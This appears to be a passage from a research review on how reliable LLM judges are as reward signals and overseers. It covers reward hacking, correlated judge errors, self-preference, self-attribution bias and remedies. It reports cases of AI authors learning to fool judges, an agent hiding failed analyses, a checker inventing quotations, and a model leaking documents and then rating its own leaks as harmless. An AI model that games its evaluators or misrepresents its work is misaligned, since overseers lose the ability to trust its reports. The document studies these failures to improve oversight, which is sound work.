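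The model's wrong answers became more convincing during training. Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training, and it accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The later ones were shorter and neatly set out, but the arithmetic was wrong. Using the judge's verdicts as the reward caused the pass rate to inflate. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

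The effect varies across runs and models. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as both author and judge, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two. Llama 3.1 8B drifted less than Qwen3-4B, probably because it started as a strict judge, accepting only 13% of its own wrong answers.

### How large the gap can get

Let *A* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate *p* has two parts, the correct answers it accepts and the wrong ones it accepts:

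$$p = A(1-m) + (1-A)f$$

Subtracting *A* gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

$$p - A = (1-A)f - Am \le 1 - A$$

The inequality holds because *f* is at most 1 and *m* is at least 0. If 200 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge can overstate the number by at most 800. In Zhou's main experiment, accuracy started at 0.209, which allows a gap of at most 0.791, and the gap after training was 0.735. When the author could reason, accuracy was 0.836 and the gap reached 0.086 out of a possible 0.164. On TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 0.893, the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were correct.

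When accuracy and pass rate come from the same answers, the bound only restates that a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so no experiment could falsify it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The informative result is how close training pushed the gap to its limit when accuracy was low. A small gap can also be misleading. After training, the reasoning author gave fewer wrong answers, but its judge still accepted 54% of them.

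A model working at the edge of its ability normally has low accuracy, and this is also where people most need help with judging. The best natural example in Zhou's study is a 1.7-billion-parameter model that wrote programs with full reasoning. It got 30% of them right, and when it judged its own work before any training, it overstated that figure by 27.5 percentage points.

### Why more judges did not help

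Zhou gave the answers to judges not involved in the training. This table shows how many of the wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, the author's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel figures come from the most favourable of three runs. Across all three, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

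Suppose half of an author's wrong answers look clumsy and half look convincing, and that each of three judges accepts 20% of the clumsy ones and 80% of the convincing ones. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. A panel that requires all three to agree accepts 0.8% of the clumsy answers and 51.2% of the convincing ones, or 26% overall, compared with 12.5% if the judges' mistakes were independent across all wrong answers. If the author learns to make all its wrong answers convincing, the panel accepts 51.2% of them.

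More generally, let *s* measure how convincing a wrong answer looks, and let qᵢ(s) be the chance that judge *i* accepts it. If every qᵢ rises with *s*, and the judges are otherwise independent, then averaging over *s* gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i q_i(s)\Big] \ge \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[q_i(s)\big]$$

The left side is the panel's actual false acceptance rate, and the right side is the rate for fully independent judges. Zhou proves that other voting rules have the same weakness, as long as an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. Under any such rule, the panel accepts a wrong answer if it convinces every judge.

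Shared errors explain only part of the 55%. Three independent judges with the rates in the table would have accepted about 47% (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Most of the failure came from each judge's own high acceptance rate, and the panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone.

Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%, so the author model had learned something that worked on judges in general. Consistent with this, Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from their model judge carried over to unseen problems with much less loss than rewards for correct answers did.

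An author can find these answers through selection alone, without training. Zhou had the 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each problem and pick the one it rated highest as judge. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the results of hidden tests grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.588 for the pick of 16. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser could change only the author's prompt. It added a stock preamble to every explanation, full of terms the judge rewarded, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%.

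### Answering before judging

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject when unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept only if they matched. False acceptance fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the author's answer. Hiding that answer gave almost the same result, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

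A second bound explains why this works. Suppose the judge reaches its own answer without any influence from the author's. It can accept a wrong answer only by arriving at the same wrong answer, which requires it to be wrong. If *S* is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the author got wrong, then

$$f \le 1 - S$$

Zhou puts the judge's accuracy at 0.93, so an independent judge should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The measured rate of 1.2% is lower because two solvers who are both wrong often get different numbers. The judge that was merely told to solve the problem accepted 71.9%, about ten times the limit, so it cannot have solved the problem independently. Zhou also uses the excess, Δ = 0.719 − 0.07, to calculate a minimum for the information leaked. If the judge did solve and compare as instructed, at least 2Δ² nats, or about 1.2 bits, leaked from the author's answer into the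 judge's supposedly independent one.

The protection is only as good as *S*. In this experiment, the same 4-billion-parameter model was right 20% of the time as an author and 93% of the time as a solver, because Zhou had stopped the author from reasoning. The judge was therefore far better at maths than the author. When a copy judges an author working at its full ability, the problems the author gets wrong are mostly ones the copy would also get wrong. *S* could then be close to 0, and the bound would allow almost any amount of false acceptance. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a reply to Zhou by the founder of a company that assesses automated evaluators, makes this objection.

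Zhou's programming results show the same pattern. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge could not solve most of the problems, and committing to a solution first widened its gap from 0.588 to 0.637. Committing first narrowed an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 0.378 to 0.227, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better.

Some of the improvement may also come from letting the judge reason at greater length. In the runs with Gemma as the author, the independent solver could use up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) to reason, while the ordinary judge could use 256.

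Independent answers also worked as a training reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the pass rate did not inflate. Accuracy stayed flat, so the method prevented the harm but did not improve the author. The method also requires answers that a program can match exactly. Two sound reviews of a research paper may share almost no sentences, and Zhou leaves such open-ended work to future research.

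### Three designs that report gains

Other groups have trained judges alongside authors and improved one or both. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a model that writes mathematical proofs and checks them. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSE*, studied a judge that learns from a copy's assessment of its reasoning. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, replaced training with a search that rewrites the programs around a language model, including the programs that judge. All three use some outside source of truth, but at different points in the loop.

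| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | Where outside truth enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | the verifier, the check on the verifier, and the prover | the scoring rules, and the verifier while the prover trains | experts score proofs and critiques early on, and mark the final proofs |
| Liu and colleagues | the judge, and its checker with it | the rubrics and the checking procedure | human-checked labels on 100 prompts decide when training stops |
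| Iacob and colleagues | the code of the authors and evaluators | the language model, and each evaluator until its replacement | human labels or test results decide which evaluator takes over |

### Experts who grade the checking

Shao and colleagues worked with proofs in ordinary language, which a program cannot grade by checking a final number. Experts scored sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to critique each proof and predict the expert's score. But a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score received the full reward even if it had invented the flaws in its critique. The experts therefore scored critiques as well, and a meta-verifier learned from those scores. Its assessment then became part of the verifier's reward.

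Here the third role, the meta-verifier, does more than add another level of judging, because it brings in expert judgements that the verifier had never learned from. The meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* brought in nothing comparable. After the change, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it.

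The prover writes a proof and then assesses it. Let *s* be the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* the prover's own score, and *m* the quality of the self-assessment. For correctly formatted output, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

A prover that writes a worthless proof earns a reward of 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof fails, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. For a half-right proof, the total reward is 0.62 if the prover assesses it accurately and at most 0.50 if it claims full marks. Before this training, the prover tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

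Author and judge are close relatives in this design. The prover starts each round from the verifier's weights, and from the second round the verifier starts from a model that has learned both jobs. The experts' part also shrinks. In the last two rounds, the system labelled new proofs by itself:

1. The verifier writes many separate critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a flaw, several meta-checks vote on whether the flaw is real.
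3. If enough of the harshest critiques survive the vote, the proof gets their score.
4. If no critique reports a flaw that survives, the proof gets full marks.
5. In unclear cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. The fourth step is worrying because if the verifier misses a certain kind of flaw in every sample, the proof gets full marks and the next verifier learns to miss that flaw too. Taking more samples from one network does not prevent this, for the same reason that Zhou's panel failed.

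The final results suggest that this did not happen much. Experts marked the proofs and gave the system full credit on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, the system generated 64 proofs per problem, critiqued each one 64 times, and kept revising the best ones. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. Competition proofs suit the method because experts largely agree on whether a proof is complete.

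### A loop with a stopping rule

Liu and colleagues train only a judge, so in their loop the author's output is itself a set of verdicts. The judge reads someone else's answer and a list of criteria, reasons about each criterion, and writes yes or no. It does this eight times. A checker with the same weights reads each attempt and scores the reasoning, and training favours the attempts that score above the average of the eight. After every step, the checker receives the judge's new weights. (Liu and colleagues describe meta-rewarding as relying on an external, frozen judge. One network played all the roles there as well, so the two methods are closer than that suggests.)

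The form of the checker's output affected whether training improved accuracy. When the checker, like the judge, wrote yes or no for each criterion, making the network more likely to write "yes" as a judge also made it more likely to write "yes" as a checker, which raised its own reward. The reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but accuracy stayed at 73%. When the checker instead gave a single score from 0 to 4, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66, and accuracy rose from 72% to 79%.

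No human label enters the reward. People verified the labels on a set of 100 prompts, and these labels serve only to decide when to stop. The stopping rule combines the judge's accuracy *A* with the checker's average error *e*, as a fraction of its scale:

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}$$

The checker's error counts double because training depends on differences between scores. If one attempt's score is off by *e* and another's is off by *e* in the opposite direction, the difference is off by 2*e*. Training should stop where *V* peaks, which was step 130 of 200 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

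| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The 100 prompts, hardest criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| The same prompts, all criteria | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Professional tasks | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Summaries (correlation with human ratings) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

After step 130, the judge kept improving on the hardest criteria of those 100 prompts but got worse at everything else in the table. The first row alone gave no reason to stop training. The checker's error revealed the problem, because by then the checker was giving mediocre reasoning a 3 or a 4 and sometimes inventing quotations to justify the score. The judge in meta-rewarding had similarly drifted towards high scores.

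The case for the combined rule rests mainly on this one model, because with Gemma 4, using accuracy alone would have led to the same stopping point. A hundred prompts is also a small sample for a decision that controls the whole loop. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories. However, Liu and colleagues tested their chosen models on other material, where those models mostly improved.

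They conclude that judge and checker should learn together. Their evidence against a frozen checker is fairly strong, since the judge reached only 62.7% on the hardest criteria with one. A frozen checker resembles a critic in recursive reward modelling that finishes training early and then falls behind. The evidence against a larger, unrelated checker is mixed. With a 27-billion-parameter model as the checker, the judge scored 79.8% on medical answers, which was worse than before training. But it did slightly better on summaries and on choosing between two answers than it did with a copy of itself as the checker.

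### Replacing the judge between rounds

When a system replaces its judge partway through, it is left with scores from two judges that may not mean the same thing. Iacob and colleagues deal with this by dividing their search into epochs:

1. One evaluator stays fixed throughout an epoch and grades all the authors.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on examples with human labels or objective results.
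3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best record on those examples takes over. In a tie, the old one stays.
4. The system erases every score that the displaced evaluator influenced, and re-grades old work when it needs to.

The comparison in the third step uses a low estimate of each evaluator's success rate, so that a short lucky run has little effect. Eight successes in ten count as 0.53, and 80 in 100 as 0.73. If every estimate is within *η* of the true rate, the new evaluator's true success rate can be at most 2*η* below the old one's. Judging therefore stays stratified in time, as it does when developers freeze a helper in amplification, but here a new evaluator can replace the old one only after doing better on outside evidence.

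The clearest gains are in programming, where tests also check the authors' work directly. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the best program the search found passed 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluation. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, and the model passed 68.8% at that setting without the search.

Results are harder to interpret when only a learned evaluator grades the work. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best writer's research papers, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator search. But individual reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the best writer's papers, one of the four reviewers came from the same search, and no person reviewed any of the papers. Given Zhou's experiment, a higher pass rate from AI judges is weak evidence of better work. On olympiad proofs, the best prover averaged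 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the search's own grader on the panel, the prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct the reviewers' bias toward AI-written papers. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted these papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. In their own search, when a new reviewer replaced an old one, the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted became examples for later reviewers to reject. The search then found a reviewer that accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time. But nobody had established that the AI papers deserved rejection, so the reviewer may have learned to recognise AI writing rather than weak research. If the human decisions used to test it covered only papers by people, the test could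 not distinguish between the two.

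## When the judge shares weights or context with the author

A judge that shares the author's weights tends to miss the author's mistakes, which seems a good reason to use an unrelated judge. But an unrelated judge may know less about the work than the author does, and the author can then mislead it, even if the judge is more capable overall.

### What the author knows

Suppose a writer agent runs 20 analyses on data that contain no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of getting at least one false positive is 64%. If the agent reports one positive analysis and leaves out the other 19, the reviewer will think that luck produces such a result only 5% of the time. A more capable reviewer would do no better, because the paper doesn't mention the other 19 analyses.

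Christiano calls this the problem of *informed oversight*. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. B's goals are given by a utility function U, and B rewards each of A's actions *y* with a score B(y). To earn the most reward, A should have to do what is best by B's standards. This works if, for every action,

$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(y)] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(y)]$$

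where the averages are those that A would expect, given everything A knows. In other words, A can't predict B's errors. In the example, the writer can predict that the reviewer will overrate the paper, so training for a good review teaches it to hide the failed analyses.

*Informed oversight* considers, as one remedy, letting B see A's thought processes as well as its action, so that B can use whatever A knows. B then has to understand something about how A thinks, which is difficult if A and B work differently internally.

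Christiano's proposed supervisor avoids much of that difficulty because it is part of the same model as the planner. One output of the network proposes plans, and another answers questions about them. People rate the plans by their consequences and the answers by their accuracy, with help from AI, and training on both ratings shapes the shared internals. The planner and supervisor also see the same data. If a plan involves an outside tool, the supervisor can mark this as risky beforehand, and if the planner goes ahead, both see the result.

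Shared weights give the supervisor access to the planner's information, but they don't ensure that the supervisor uses it. Christiano's research has concentrated on this failure, in which the planner relies on a fact about the world that the supervisor's answers don't reflect. People can't easily correct the failure through training if they don't know the fact themselves.

Sharing weights or context helps when the author knows something that the judge would otherwise miss. It doesn't help when neither recognises a mistake, and it may make the judge lenient. A judge might rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others, which is *self-preference*. It might rate an output more kindly because the conversation presents it as the judge's own, which is *self-attribution bias*. Or it might make the same mistakes as the author without being lenient, which is *correlated error*. All three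 can lead to undeserved approval, but they need different fixes.

### Whether judges prefer their own work

In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models favoured their own summaries of news articles. Models better at recognising their own writing favoured it more, and fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. This suggested that a model could recognise its own work and reward it. But a model might choose its own summary because that summary is better, or choose almost at random because it can't tell which is better.

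In January 2026, Roytburg and colleagues tested the second possibility. They took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for the replacement. The judge could not favor its own answer in the second comparison, so only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, that difference was about a tenth of the bias that the older method would have measured.

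When they repeated the 2024 experiment this way, the preference reversed. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 47% chance of winning, 23 percentage points lower than it gave other models' inferior summaries. The size of the reversal is uncertain because it rests on about a hundred summaries and GPT-5 judged which were inferior. Still, the result removes most of the original evidence for favouritism.

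Some larger models kept a preference for their own answers. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar but noisier. This check is useful because a judge that merely rated the wrong answer as correct would have accepted it from any model.

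*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, April 2026) tested whether judges favour their own outputs when the correct verdict is a matter of fact. Each judge read a single output and decided whether it met a stated criterion, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. A program supplied the correct verdict. For each of 12 judges, the researchers divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failing outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

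On the instruction tests, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On 5,685 software tests, most judges were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 still judged 97% of the tests correctly, so its ratio sounds worse than it is. A judge that wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would also have a ratio of 20.

GPT-5 is also a strong programmer, so its failures might be harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, though the easiest group had none of these errors. For OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell from 6 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is no clear preference.

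Correlated error could account for much of even a ratio of 14, so the ratio doesn't establish that GPT-5 favours its own code. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, its program will fail, and it may misread the problem the same way when it judges the program and miss the failure. It would miss failures less often in other models' programs, which fail for other reasons. Grouping programs by their average difficulty wouldn't remove a misunderstanding peculiar to GPT-5.

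Pombal and colleagues found smaller effects on medical conversations, where many of the criteria are matters of opinion, but these effects still matter in practice because a few points could decide the order of two leading models. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100 compared with a majority vote of five judges, after adjusting for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points, while the two Llama models showed no strong preference.

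A study from October came to a more sceptical conclusion. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment that Walter Laurito and colleagues had published in 2025. Five models and a person had each described the same products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between the human description and one of the model-written ones. Żatuchin modelled how often selector *j* chose the text of generator *i* as

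$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *aᵢ* is how appealing a generator's writing is in general, *bⱼ* is how much a selector likes model-written text in general, and *e* is noise. The term γ applies only when a model judges its own writing, so it measures the model's extra preference for its own text.

Over 21,828 choices, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin tested how easily chance could produce this by reshuffling which selector counted as "self" for each generator, and 17 of the 120 possible arrangements gave a premium at least as large. The design would almost certainly have detected a premium of five points but could easily miss one below about four. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares that the question bears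 on its business.

All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones in 77% to 95% of cases, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. Replacing one of these models with another to avoid self-preference would have left most of the bias towards model-written text in place.

The average across judges may also hide opposite tendencies. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare their own answers with answers that two other AI judges had rated equally good. They counted only choices that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed, and subtracted a baseline from comparisons between other models' answers. Eight judges favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves, and three were close to neutral. Self-preference scores ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet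 4.5.

These scores need caution because the baseline counts every pair of answers in both directions, so a judge that consistently prefers one answer always adds one success and one failure. The baseline therefore accounts for a judge's inconsistency but not for the general appeal of its writing. If every judge liked LongCat's style, LongCat would appear to favour itself. Żatuchin's model has a separate term for the general appeal of a model's writing.

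The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most self-critical judge in Yang and colleagues' comparison, was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failed software tests as those of unrelated models. A judge that is fair on one task may therefore be biased on another. Overall, the 2026 studies support a real self-preference in some models on some tasks, but it is much smaller than the early figures suggested and often hard to separate from shared mistakes.

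### The same patch in two places

Self-attribution bias is easier to isolate because an experimenter can keep the judge and the work the same and change only how the work is presented. Each turn in a chatbot conversation is marked as the user's or the assistant's. When a coding agent writes a patch (a small change to a program), the patch appears in an assistant turn. If the developer then asks, "How good is it?", the agent is judging work that the conversation presents as its own.

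Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three arrangements:

1. *Fresh context.* A new conversation begins, and the user supplies the work and asks for a rating.
2. *Previous turn.* The work appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user asks for a rating as a follow-up.
3. *Same turn.* The model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

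Every model rated work more favourably in the second or third arrangement in at least some settings. In the programming test, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness, and automatic tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

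The score was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in a previous turn, and 0.89 when the model rated its own patch in the same turn. This means the judge ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in a fresh context and 11 in 100 in the same turn. These figures are for one judge rather than an average over the ten models, and the paper identifies that judge as Claude Sonnet 4 in one place and GPT-5 in another.

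The ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones, so a developer couldn't correct the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating. The ratings of the two groups would still overlap.

The effect was also large for security. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in program files, disguised as instructions from the maintainers, that led models to write insecure code. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed the instructions. In one setting, self-attribution made a judge five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It rated some of these leaks 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation presented them as its own actions. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

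Letting the judge reason for longer made no consistent difference. Stating who had written the patch in a fresh-context prompt also had little effect. A given model's ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt named the judge, another model or nobody as the author.

The bias depended on whether the judge had really written the work. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the assistant's turn, the bias mostly disappeared, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the arrangements that had caused problems before. The judge must therefore respond to something in its own patches, though the experiment doesn't show what. It might recognise its own style, or the patch might better fit its existing approach to the problem.

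The bias is easy to overlook because developers often test a judge on a stored collection of examples, which they can reuse for every model. Those examples come from other models or from people, so they don't trigger the full effect. Such a test can even show the opposite bias. When the judges rated fixed essays for harmfulness, seven of the ten were harsher on an essay presented as their own, with Gemma 3 27B harsher by 2.4 points out of 10.

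In a fresh context, the model that wrote the patches identified almost perfectly which ones worked, so shared weights weren't the main problem in that test. The tests were simple, however. Khullar and colleagues didn't study long working sessions and had few examples of models taking seriously harmful actions of their own accord.

### What a label does

In another experiment, simply stating who the author was did change ratings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The models then judged these selections. They wrote no stories, so their prose could not identify them, although each had recognisable habits of selection.

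When the judges didn't know which model had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But models that chose well tended to receive high scores from all the judges. After adjusting for this and for each judge's severity, Chae and colleagues found that judges scored their own selections 0.18 points higher overall on a seven-point scale. The difference fell to 0.003 points when they left out two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores.

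They then matched selections that a judge had rated about equally and told the judge that each one was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", which was true half the time. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, while the true author had no detectable effect on the score. Six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Two only raised scores for work labelled as their own, one only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels.

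A second test used research proposals that another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10, mostly through higher scores for novelty and excitement. The label also lowered the feasibility score by 0.1, so it didn't make judges more lenient on every criterion.

These results conflict with those of Khullar and colleagues less than they seem. A shift of 0.43 on a seven-point scale is about 7% of the range, and the half a point that Khullar and colleagues considered small is about 5% of theirs. Shifts of this size are small compared with a risk rating dropping from 9 to 0, but large enough to matter when two pieces of work are close in quality. Labels may also influence judgments of taste, such as rating stories, more than judgments of whether a patch works.

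### Mistakes in common

A judge can be free of both biases and still approve the author's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how alike two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the measure first allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

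Here *c*_obs is how often the models agree, and *c*_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of just its first choice.

Suppose an author and a judge each get 10% of two-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5 and both are wrong on 5.5%. The judge then shares 55% of the author's mistakes, compared with 10% under independence. In general, if both have an error rate *e*, the share of the author's mistakes that the judge also makes is

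$$e + \kappa(1-e)$$

If both models improve until they get only 2% of questions wrong and κ stays at 0.5, the judge still shares 51% of the author's mistakes. The author makes fewer mistakes, but checking removes only a slightly larger share of them than before.

Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose errors resemble their own. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions in 14 subjects, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

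Across the nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. They tended to be weaker for larger judges.

Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. But a judge without that bias would produce the same pattern if it marked answers by what it believed to be true, because it would accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, whoever wrote it. Żatuchin makes a similar point about an older experiment in which models seemed to prefer background passages they had written themselves. Those passages repeated what the models already believed, so the experiment could not separate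 a preference for their own text from agreement with its content.

Later studies have also found leniency within model families. Żatuchin's review mentions one from 2026 in which judges from four open-weight families never scored their own output, but still gave other models in their own family an extra 3.4 to 8.4 points. Another compared AI judges with physicians on clinical questions and found same-family advantages of 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Gemma models. Shared mistakes and shared taste could each contribute to these figures.

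Goel and colleagues found that the leading models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, and this trend worried them most. Their evidence is from early 2025, and the models of late 2026 may differ. But later work found overlap among AI reviewers of scientific papers, and Zhou's panel accepted the same wrong answers, which suggests that the problem has continued.

Differences between models are also useful in training. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models gained more on tasks where the two had differed more before training. A strong model may therefore learn more from a supervisor that makes different mistakes, even if that supervisor is less capable overall.

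### What each remedy separates

| Remedy | What it separates | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | the verdict from the conversation that produced the work | self-attribution bias | self-preference and correlated error |
| Hidden authorship | the verdict from any statement of who did the work | bias from labels | recognition of the judge's own style, and correlated error |
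| Steering | the verdict from internal activity linked to self-preference | unjustified votes for the judge's own work | correlated error |
| Different model family | the judge's weights from the author's | bias towards the judge's own work, and some correlated error | mistakes and tastes that the families share |

The simplest of these is to start a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action and the transcript that led to it into a new conversation, where the judge reads them as material supplied by the user. This keeps much of what informed oversight requires, because the judge can still see the failed analyses if the author recorded them. It takes more compute than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the existing conversation. It also doesn't help the judge catch a mistake in the patch that the model would make again from scratch. Asking a copy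 to commit to its own answer first fails for the same reason.

Hiding authorship means leaving the label out rather than replacing it with "another model wrote this." In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, most judges marked work down when they read that label, so using it would replace unearned leniency with unearned harshness. Chae and colleagues leave open whether removing labels works reliably in other settings. Removing the label makes little difference if the judge stays in the author's conversation, because the position of the work already implies who wrote it.

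A judge may also recognise its own work without a label. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that self-preference persists when authorship is hidden. Żatuchin's review mentions an experiment in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and let the majority decide. This makes it harder for one familiar feature to determine the verdict, and it reduced the measured bias by an average of 31.5%, though neither method gives the judge knowledge it lacks.

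Barzdukas and colleagues tried to remove a judge's preference for its own writing by changing its *activations*, the numbers each layer of the network produces as the model reads text. They recorded these while Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other companies decided by majority vote which summary was better. The researchers averaged the activations separately for biased and unbiased verdicts, then added the difference between the averages, called a steering vector, to the activations during later verdicts. They also found a vector by a second method, optimisation.

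| Method | Unjustified votes for itself that changed | Justified votes for itself that changed | Correct votes for the rival that changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Averaging, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaging, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimisation, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimisation, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 49% | 11% | 8% |

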